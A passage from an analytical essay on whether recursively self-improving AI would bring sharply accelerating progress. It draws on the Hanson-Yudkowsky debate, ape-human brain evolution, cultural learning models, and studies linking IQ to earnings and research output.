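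Hanson grants that this ability would be new and could make a difference. But he points out that many dozens of factors have affected growth over the past few million years, with some becoming more important and others fading. Growth has made a large, sudden and lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. So one more factor is unlikely to cause another jump unless we have good reason to think it unusually powerful. If there have been 60 factors, for example, about one in 20 caused a jump.

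He adds that the three jumps seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. His growth study found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. The whole economy later reached the same 15-year doubling time. He took this as a weak sign that industrial growth depended on specialists who published their results for one another. If sharing matters most, an AI improving itself alone would lack the main source of the earlier accelerations.

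The argument from dozens of factors is a reasonable starting point, but the factors are hard to count. Printing, paper and the postal service could count as three factors or as one. A forecaster who counts only changes as fundamental as a new way of building minds will have a much shorter list, and jumps will make up a larger share of it. The argument is more convincing against the whole basement scenario, which also requires the AI to stay ahead of everyone else, than against the simpler claim that redesigned minds would speed up growth.

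Hanson also returns to his 2008 warning about untested abstractions. He thinks forecasters should start instead with concepts that a large community of researchers has found useful on related problems, which for broad growth in capability means the economics of growth.

But growth economists had little reason to develop a concept of mind quality, so a rule that favours their concepts will neglect it whether or not it matters. Researchers can still test the concept where minds differ, for instance by comparing species or people.

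### Which past cases should count?

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that anyone can choose a set of past cases that leads to the forecast they want. He calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". In Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he gives three examples:

- Hanson compares self-improving AI with farming and industry, and predicts that the whole economy will speed up.
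- A blogger called taw compares it with religious prophecies of a new world, none of which came true, and predicts that nothing will happen.
- Yudkowsky, if he had to play, would compare it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and predict a break with everything before it.

Nobody can tell from the similarities alone which of the three comparisons will look obvious after the event. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Weak Inside View* made the related point that Hanson's list could have included many other shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life.

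Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well for some questions. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others who only estimated a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to complete essays ten days early but finished one day early. When researchers asked about past essays, the students said they usually finished one day early. They would have forecast more accurately by using their record and ignoring their plans.

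Past years can be used to forecast when someone will finish their Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it. His *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) imagines a person who always finishes Christmas shopping one day before Christmas, and who therefore expects to finish writing a textbook one day before the deadline. Farming and self-improving AI seem to him at least as different as shopping and textbooks. His *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) took much the same position, saying that an outside view requires a record of what happened the last dozen times somebody tried nearly the same thing.

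Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only vague predictions, such as that an AI able to improve itself will at some point improve very quickly. Hanson had warned in 2008 that people usually find excuses for treating the present case as an exception, and that they like reasoning about details because it shows off their knowledge. Yudkowsky took this as an attempt to stop the discussion. Hanson replied that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and objected to the concepts they used. He asked Yudkowsky to explain what details the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how accurate other people's forecasts using those concepts had been. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he added that a similarity may look superficial only to someone who lacks the concepts to see what lies behind it.

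Yudkowsky is right that three or four transitions over hundreds of millions of years are not comparable to a dozen Christmases of shopping, but this doesn't show that his own method is more reliable. The shopping experiments are a reason to distrust people's detailed reasoning about a plan they have never carried out, and nobody has yet watched a machine redesign itself all the way to superintelligence. His predictions are vaguer than a shopper's, which makes them less likely to be wrong but also harder to check.

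### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Their 2008 debate also produced predictions about how AI research would develop, and some of these have since become testable.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Today's leading systems don't use it |
| Which will come first, AI or emulated brains? | Emulations, slightly more likely | AI | AI is far ahead |
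| Will AI projects be able to use one another's improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | Hardly at all | Most projects adopted similar neural networks, and improvements spread quickly |
| How much does computing power matter? | A great deal | Much less than better algorithms | Vastly more computing power made much of the progress possible |

About fifteen years after the debate, one reader searched the 700-page record for predictions like these and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. Other readers disagreed, and some pointed out that algorithms had also improved very quickly and that separately trained language models still could not easily exchange what they had learned. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008. The growth of computing power has not refuted this guess, though it shows that researchers took a very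 different route.

Hanson expected AI to need accumulated human knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected it to do largely without, and both can claim support. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky presented this as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. He can also point to language models, which can do a much wider range of things and learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

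The results give some support to Hanson's advice about categories. He expected designs to converge and improvements to spread because most technologies develop that way, and he was right. But his predictions were about an industry in which people did the research, so they do not test what happens when AI systems take over the work of improving themselves, which is the main disagreement. Neither man has given up his position. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on Hanson's website, includes an April 2023 podcast episode titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong".

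### Two entries that were changes in minds

In June 2008, Hanson published a list of four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming, and industry. The first two were changes in brain hardware. So if Hanson's list is right, the long record contains the variation in minds that economic data lack.

This helps Yudkowsky's case. Few of the dozens of factors that have affected growth were new kinds of minds, but two of the four great transitions involved one. By Hanson's own method, a change in minds should then be more likely than an ordinary new factor to cause a jump.

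The same record also contains evidence on the other side. Hanson estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years. Most of those doublings led to no transition on his list, so bigger brains were not enough to cause one. He also attributes the arrival of humans mostly to better sharing of innovations. Perhaps human brains mattered mainly because they let people learn from one another. If so, a still better brain might add much less.

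In Hanson's table, hunting grew about 150 times as fast as the mode before it, and industry about 140 times as fast. These similar speedups don't show that new minds are worth no more than new machines, because the figure for hunting compares the growth of a human population with the growth of animal brains, and Hanson says the two are not directly comparable. In both early cases, natural selection improved the brains. No animal used its discoveries to design a better brain, so even the longer list has no example of cognitive reinvestment.

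Hanson sees a trend towards more equal gains over the last three transitions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), which makes him doubt that one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he thinks early humans won a decisive advantage because other species could neither copy their innovations nor trade with them. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a smaller advantage because other people could copy them and trade with them. The arrival of humans, the transition in which minds changed, was therefore the most unequal of the three. An AI transition would be more like farming if rivals could copy the improvements, as AI companies have done so far, and more like the arrival of humans if they could not.

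In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system would influence his view, particularly evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

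## What does the step from apes to humans show?

Anatomists have found no obvious design feature of the kind Hanson asked about. The human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have farmed, written books and landed on the Moon. In the six or seven million years since the two lineages separated, natural selection has changed human brain hardware far more than anything has in the ten thousand years since farming began. Comparing humans with apes should therefore give better evidence about the returns to intelligence than growth data do. But humans also became far more numerous and learned to pass on what they knew, and these changes could account for much of the difference between what humans and apes have achieved.

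### Three times the neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension and counting cell nuclei in small samples. The review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans, compared with an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, that range means humans have about 2.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

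The additional neurons are distributed much as expected in a large primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that the human brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected proportion of neurons in the cerebral cortex, which does much of the brain's reasoning and planning. About 19% of human neurons are in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, compared with 12% to 25% in most mammals.

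Elephants show that neither brain size nor the total number of neurons is enough for human-level intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, and that brain is about three times as large as a human's. But 97.5% of the neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human cortex.

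These counts do not measure how well the neurons work together. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* raises the possibility that human abilities "might simply reflect" the number of neurons. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between apes and humans is mostly in the brain's algorithms. He argues that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. This assumes that early humans could have fed a larger brain; if they couldn't, a shortage of food could explain the delay.

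Multiplying neurons by three or four doesn't always have a large effect. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, but nothing very dramatic followed from the step from monkeys to apes.

### Why did brains grow instead of shrinking?

Yudkowsky tries to learn more from the fact that brains grew at all. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which could otherwise go to, for example, a stronger immune system. If the immune system made better use of that energy, people with slightly smaller brains would leave more descendants. Brains would shrink until a little more energy for either the brain or the immune system would increase the number of descendants by about the same amount.

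Suppose a mutation then improves the brain's algorithms, so it can do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that the brain should shrink if early humans had little use for more thinking. A household that already has enough light will spend less on electricity after buying more efficient bulbs. Similarly, a hunter who can already outwit a deer may gain little from outwitting it more easily.

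The brain should also shrink if additional neurons produce little additional thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes 1 unit of work, while the first hot dog takes 1 unit and each one after that takes 1 more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. If buns took no work, 54 units would still make only nine meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, a brain might save neurons in one region but be unable to use them because another region limited its thinking.

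But human brains grew. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional neurons more valuable at any given brain size, so that the benefits of a much larger brain outweighed its drawbacks. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may find so many new uses for it that they spend more on it in total. For any one set of algorithms, each additional neuron could still have added less than the one before.

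Another explanation for the growth in brain size is that energy became easier to obtain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame a limit on energy that still restricts the brains of other great apes. Cooking could have helped, since cooked food provides more calories. According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, *Homo erectus* began using fire about 1.5 million years ago. If food became easier to obtain, a larger brain could have become worthwhile even with the old algorithms. Cooking may have started too late to be the original cause, because DeSilva and colleagues found that rapid growth began about 2.1 million years ago, though people may have used fire before the earliest surviving traces. Eating more meat could have had a similar effect. Whatever the source of the energy, additional neurons must have brought some benefit, or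 selection would not have favoured them.

### Better thinking and more children

The growth of the brain reflects two returns multiplied together, any improvement in thinking from a larger brain and any increase in surviving children from better thinking. Suppose a 10% larger brain improves thinking by 1%, and each 1% improvement in thinking produces 5% more surviving children. Selection would favour the larger brain equally if it improved thinking by 5% and each 1% improvement produced 1% more surviving children. But only the first return matters for estimating what a larger artificial mind could discover.

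Sexual selection could make the second return misleadingly large. If everybody wants to marry the person who seems cleverest, being slightly cleverer than a rival could mean many more children without many more discoveries. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition should lower estimates of what better thinking would be worth to an AI. The link between thinking ability and number of children can also be weak. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human ability, had only one child.

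Yudkowsky admits that we can learn very little from a fourfold increase in brain size about how much thinking improves when a brain grows but its algorithms stay the same. He also isn't sure that it sets an upper limit on the benefit of larger brains, because the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal may have limited brain size. He doubts that this limit was strict, though, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people.

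Recent evolution also limits his argument. Brains stopped growing long before farming and later became smaller. By his reasoning about the earlier growth, extra thinking or neurons must have become less valuable to the people who had them, and he accepts that this may have happened. The evidence for strong returns therefore comes from the period when brains were approaching their present size, and an AI more capable than people would be outside the range it covers.

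The fossil record counts against the pessimistic view that each further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing hardware. *Australopithecus* had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky argues that the step from there to modern humans did not need a brain a hundred times larger, even after five million years of changes to its algorithms.

### Did improvements become harder to find?

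Yudkowsky sees no sign in human evolution that brains became steadily harder to improve. If they had, later steps should have taken much longer than earlier ones, but the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took less time than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. His impression from tools, campfires and throat anatomy is that progress was steady or slightly accelerating.

Selection for intelligence may have become stronger, however, which could have hidden the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a small advantage s in surviving offspring, then in a population of N

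chance that it spreads to everybody = 2 × s

generations it needs = 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives its carriers 3% more children has a 6% chance of spreading to everybody, which takes about 875 generations. If the advantage were a thousand times smaller, the chance would be 0.006% and the spread would take about 875,000 generations, longer than humans and chimpanzees have been separate. So the mutations that improved human brains cannot have brought only minute advantages. But the advantage here is again in the number of children, and it could have stayed large while the improvements in thinking became smaller.

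His other argument is that if progress had become much harder for the leading species, others should have nearly caught up. Many species are poisonous, for instance, and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans did have close competitors in the Neanderthals and Denisovans, who survived until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans may have helped to eliminate them, so the fact that only one species remains is weak evidence that it was far ahead.

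### Geniuses and butterflies

The main alternative to Yudkowsky's account is that humans succeed because they learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a society that does this a collective brain. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior after trying to live on nardoo, a fern that local people ate regularly. They probably did not know how to prepare it safely. They had human brains but lacked knowledge that nobody could have worked out in a few weeks.

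Henrich uses an imaginary pair of populations to show how much learning from others matters. One in ten "geniuses" works out a particular invention alone, but each genius has only one friend to learn from. Only one in a thousand "butterflies" works it out, but each has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention manages to copy it half the time. If p is the share of people who end up with it, then

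geniuses: p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p

butterflies: p = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5 × p)^10

The solutions are 18% for the geniuses and 99.9% for the butterflies, although the geniuses are a hundred times as inventive.

The same equation shows how a small improvement in learning could produce an enormous change. In the table, the butterflies still have ten friends, and only their chance of copying successfully varies.

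| Chance of copying from a friend who has the invention | Share of butterflies who end up with it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

At 5%, ten people who have the invention pass it on to five others on average, so it keeps dying out. At 20%, they pass it on to twenty, and it spreads to most of the population. If apes are just below the threshold at which inventions spread and humans are above it, a modest change in the brain could have had huge effects when it crossed that threshold, while a similar change today would have hardly any.

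But the model follows only one invention. Nearly all geniuses with ten friends each would also have it, and they would invent new things a hundred times as often. So the model doesn't imply that individual ability matters less once people learn from one another. Ability may matter more, because everyone benefits from each discovery.

### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether humans are better than other apes at thinking in general or mainly at learning from others. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, too young to read. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects, judging quantities and using tools. Others were social, such as copying a solution or understanding what another individual was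 trying to do.

The children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on the physical tests, but the children did better than both species of ape on the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, not simply more general intelligence. In their view, these skills let children acquire the knowledge of their group, which later makes them better at everything else.

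The subjects' ages make this conclusion less certain. Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* gives the apes' ages as three to 21, so many were adults or nearly so, while the children's brains had years of development ahead. A gap in physical reasoning could therefore appear later for reasons other than culture. The testers were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

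The tests may also miss differences that matter. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques did about as well as apes on most of the tests, despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens were comparable to apes on a similar set. If ravens can match chimpanzees on such tests, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are not strong evidence that their brains are equally capable.

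Social and individual ability may have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems by themselves. We would expect this result if selection for learning from others also made brains better at learning alone.

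### Are the big gains already in the past?

The cultural explanation suggests that much of the human advantage was a one-time gain, because humans could begin accumulating knowledge only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a similar argument about abstract thought, describing the arrival of conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one. He quotes Hanson, who doubts that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. People can understand things abstractly, which goldfish seem unable to do, and they already know a good deal about how minds work.

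Yudkowsky takes both versions seriously but finds the one about communication stronger. He agrees that going from no sharing of knowledge to 1% of what is possible might bring a larger gain than going from 1% to 99%. But the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, which would be odd if the main benefit came from the first 1%. In response to the version about abstract thought, he points out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. If some humans cannot grasp ideas that others can, the species has probably not reached a level at which every idea is thinkable.

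His more general answer is that humans are unlikely to have passed every important threshold, because they are a young species and lack abilities such as moving onto larger hardware or rewriting their own algorithms. This is a good reason not to assume that large gains are over, but it doesn't show how much any of these abilities would add.

It's also unclear whether the gains from better copying ever run out. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If a skill passes from person to person and each has a 90% chance of learning it correctly, it will last for ten people on average. At 95% it will last for twenty, and at 99% for a hundred. In the butterfly model, better copying eventually makes no difference because everybody already has the invention, but for a long and complicated skill, every reduction in errors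 may help.

### Was natural selection looking for technology?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for inventing tools or doing science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. Engineers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so they should find such improvements early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did between apes and humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the apes to a company that makes excellent products but has neglected to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start.

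Ngo considers three possible reasons why other animals never developed advanced culture, and very roughly estimates the probability that each is the most important. He puts 45% on individuals gaining too little from culture for selection to favour it, for instance because speech is useless without a listener. This reason fits Christiano's account best. Ngo puts 40% on culture being of little use to an animal without other mental skills, and 15% on it being too complicated to evolve without them. If either of these last two reasons is the main one, an AI might also improve suddenly once it had all the necessary skills.

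Ngo adds that engineers overlook things too. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in 1969. A reader's reply, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, accepts that simple improvements to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved. It argues that what matters is whether AI researchers would miss similar improvements.

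Yudkowsky answers that the generality of human brains still needs explaining. Selection favoured brains that were good at chipping stone and outwitting other people, and the same brains turned out to be able to do nuclear physics. He infers that a fairly small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming for. That is a good argument that such changes are possible, but it doesn't show that AI researchers will come across one suddenly. After following the exchange, Alexander came to think that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

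Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects to this argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He points out that an animal starts learning from scratch and loses what it has learned when it dies, while genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Culture let humans build on what their predecessors had learned, so progress suddenly became much faster. AI developers don't discard everything a system has learned before each small change to its design, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI. Language models also benefit from human culture from the start, because they learn from human writing.

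Christiano's and Pope's objections are about how suddenly AI will improve, and they are stronger on that question than on the size of the returns to intelligence. If a simple change to a chimpanzee's brain would have made it much better at technology, the return to that change would have been very large. This doesn't tell us whether similar changes are still available to a mind that is already good at technology.

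### A large return with no number attached

Population alone cannot explain why humans accumulated far more technology than chimpanzees. About a million humans were alive in 300,000 BC, by Kremer's figures, and Africa may have had a similar number of chimpanzees as recently as 1900. Yet the early humans, who had larger brains, had fire and carefully shaped wooden spears, whereas chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs.

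Even if culture explains most of human success, there was still a return to better brain hardware. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or do algebra, so the ability to absorb a culture must depend partly on an inherited brain. If that ability explains most of human success, better hardware produced an enormous gain by improving how people learn from one another. The cultural explanation mainly casts doubt on whether a further improvement would produce a similar gain.

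Growth data don't determine σ, the exponent on the quality of minds, q, in the idea production function, because q hardly varied. It differs between apes and humans, but we don't know by how much, and the stock of knowledge changed along with it. Suppose that human brains make discoveries a thousand times as fast as ape brains, all else equal. If q is proportional to the number of neurons, it has tripled, and σ must be about 6.3, because 3 to the power 6.3 is about 1,000. If q is instead a hundred times as high in humans, σ is 1.5. With a fixed number of researchers whose minds improve in proportion to technology, growth would accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second.

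## What do differences among people show?

Comparing apes with humans mixes the effect of better brains with the effect of more knowledge, because only humans have libraries. People alive today can draw on much the same knowledge, but they differ in how quickly they learn and how well they reason. Part of this variation is inherited. If abler people produce much more than others, that difference is evidence about the returns to intelligence. Growth data cannot supply such evidence because average brains hardly changed while economies grew.

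Test scores measure brain hardware imperfectly, as the Flynn effect shows. But researchers have tested very large numbers of people and then recorded how they did in life.

### Test scores and pay

Strenze (2007), *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, pooled longitudinal studies, which test people first and record their success later, so a good job can't have raised the earlier score. A correlation is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise together exactly. The correlation between intelligence and education was 0.56, based on 59 samples with 84,828 people (Strenze, 2015). For income it was only about 0.2, so people who scored one standard deviation above average had incomes that were, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Test scores predicted success well, but not overwhelmingly better than school grades or the parents' social position.

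Even a low correlation between IQ and income can mean a noticeable difference in pay, because incomes vary so much. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) used a survey that had followed thousands of Americans since 1979. With various other characteristics held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $3,500 to $9,200 for 15 points (one standard deviation). Zagorsky found no clear relation between IQ and wealth.

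Nearly all young men in Sweden used to take an ability test for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to Linköping University (2023), ability was also unrelated to differences in prestige among leading occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament.

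The study doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay at the top, because it measures how able the highest earners are, not how much the most able people earn. Suppose every IQ point raises pay by 1%, without limit, and one person in a thousand also wins a lottery that multiplies their pay by fifty. The highest-paid people will then be lottery winners of average ability, even though each extra IQ point still raises pay by 1% for the most able people. Keuschnigg and colleagues themselves suggest that luck and family resources explain extreme success better than ability does.

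The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* set out to check it with similar Finnish records. In a 2024 paper on Finland and Norway, Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no plateau, as average ability kept rising among the highest earners.

### Mathematicians and inventors

An intelligence explosion depends on discovery, which pay measures poorly. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked at research directly by tracing all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

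These teenagers were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, yet the differences between them still predicted their careers. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point went with:

- a rise of one percentage point in the chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics;
- 2.6% more mathematical publications;
- 4.3% more citations by other mathematicians.

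An advantage of 11 points would therefore mean about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with others who narrowly missed one, and found no sign that the medal itself helped by creating opportunities.

The figures for publications include people who left mathematics and published nothing. Only about 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, so part of the gain comes from high scorers being more likely to become mathematicians. A second comparison avoids this problem because it includes only people with doctorates in the subject. Medallists published more and were cited more than other graduates, including those from the ten leading departments. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely as a graduate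 of those departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, covers a wider range of careers. It gave American children of about 13 the SAT, a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds, because most tests for their age are too easy to distinguish between the best pupils. In a 2008 paper, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants from the top 1% in ability, whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. Those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This held even among people with the same highest degree, so the difference was not simply due to abler participants staying at university longer.

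Both studies count against the common belief that ability stops mattering once a person is clever enough. The top 1% is a broad group, since it begins at an IQ of about 135 and one person in ten thousand scores above about 156.

### Iodine in the salt

In all these studies, more able people may also have had other advantages. A better test would raise people's ability through some outside cause and measure the effect. The United States came close to such a test in 1924, when the Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt across the country. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a baby's brain depends on before birth. Some regions had very little iodine in their soil and water, and many people there had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. The salt was meant to prevent goitre, but it also protected the brains of children whose mothers ate it during pregnancy.

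James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated iodine's effect on ability from the records of Americans who enlisted in the Second World War. They had no individual test scores, but they knew that the army tended to send higher-scoring recruits to the Air Forces. In regions short of iodine, men born after 1924 were more likely to go there than men born slightly earlier, relative to the same comparison in other regions. From this, Feyrer and colleagues estimated that iodine raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, and by about 3.5 points on average nationwide.

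Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues made a similar comparison for earnings. They found that iodised salt raised the later incomes of children born in iodine-deficient areas by 11%, mostly because of gains among young women, some of whom would otherwise not have had paid jobs. If both estimates applied to the same people, each IQ point would be worth about 0.7% more income. But the estimates come from differently defined groups, and better health may also have raised incomes.

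Giving people iodine is the closest historical example of improving brain hardware on a large scale within a few years. It is good evidence that such improvements raise earnings. But, as with other gains from better nutrition, the children who benefited ended up with the same kind of brain as everybody else.

### Three obstacles to extrapolation

**The human range is narrow.** Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann, who did important work in mathematics, physics and computing, was far more than twice as productive in science as an average person of his day, although his brain was not twice the normal size. Among humans, brain volume has a correlation of only about 0.3 with IQ, and good childhood nutrition may account for part of that. Small differences between brains can therefore go with very large differences in achievement. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve minds, but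 human brains are too similar to show how far the improvement could go.

IQ scores make extrapolation even harder. They are rankings that psychologists convert to a bell curve, so a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times as much intelligence as a score of 100. Among eight billion people, the top rank corresponds to a score of around 195, and a mind beyond all of them would have no defined score. Studies of people cannot directly supply σ, the exponent on quality of mind, because they don't measure how many times better one mind is than another.

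The table shows three ways output might rise with ability if the scale could continue. In all three, the first point above average raises output by about 1%.

| Points above average | Gains compound | Gains add up in a straight line | Gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 45 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| 500 | 145 | 6 | 2 |

At 15 points above average, a study could hardly distinguish the three curves. At 45 points the gap is larger, but only about one person in 700 scores that high. At 500 points, output is 145 times the average person's on one curve and twice the average person's on another.

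**Earnings can understate output.** An inventor whose work benefits millions of people usually collects only a small part of its value to them. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If ability matters most for work of this kind, studies of pay will greatly underestimate what ability contributes.

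Pay can also overstate the returns to greater intelligence. A clever lawyer may earn a lot by beating slightly less clever lawyers, but if all lawyers improved equally, they would win the same cases as before. The iodine study has this weakness too, because it compares regions, and some of the children who gained may have taken good jobs that others would have had.

Measures of research also have this problem. The Fields Medal goes to at most four people every four years. If every mathematician became twice as good, the number of medals would stay the same, so being fifty times as likely to win one doesn't mean producing fifty times as much mathematics. University posts are limited too. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991 displaced some American ones. Counting only the newcomers' publications therefore overstates the increase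 in the total.

**Ability comes with other advantages.** Parents who pass on genes that help with learning often provide books and good schools too. In a 2018 review of studies covering about 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that an extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. A simple comparison of high and low scorers will therefore overstate the effect of ability, because it includes some of the effects of education and family.

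The Olympiad data show how much circumstances matter. Contestants from poor countries produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Each additional point in the contest is associated with 2.6% more publications, so the publication gap is as large as the one associated with a 13-point difference in score. Agarwal and Gaule suggest possible reasons, including weaker universities and a greater need to choose well-paid work. They also cite a study by Alex Bell and colleagues, who found that American children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes.

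Such confounding inflates estimates of the effect of ability, but it can also hide what ability could achieve with better opportunities. A brilliant teenager who never reaches a good university appears in the data as someone with high ability who achieved little. An AI company, by contrast, would presumably give its best system all the computers and papers it could use.

I find the results for research more relevant than those for pay, because an intelligence explosion would depend on what the most capable minds could discover. The research results suggest that the returns to ability remain substantial at the top of the human range, but they can't show whether the same would be true far above it.

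### Can numbers make up for ability?

If enough ordinary minds could do the work of a better one, the growth record would be more useful than it has seemed so far, since it contains plenty of evidence about adding people. Yudkowsky doubts that they could. He ranks the ways of spending a given amount of computing power on minds as follows:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He argues that speed is more valuable than quantity because many tasks have to happen in order. A fast worker can do ten jobs one after another, but ten slow workers can't share out a job in which each step depends on the one before. Similarly, he argues that ten times as many researchers, each with a brain a fifth as large as ours, would probably achieve less than we do, because ideas pass between people much more slowly than within a single brain. On quality, he says that no number of chimpanzees could do a human's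 intellectual work.

In chess programs, better algorithms (quality) have more than made up for weaker hardware (size). Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on a machine about a fifth as fast. With a gap of 500 rating points, the stronger side should take about 95% of the points in a match. Chess is an unusually easy case, though, because programmers can find out whether a change helps by playing thousands of games.

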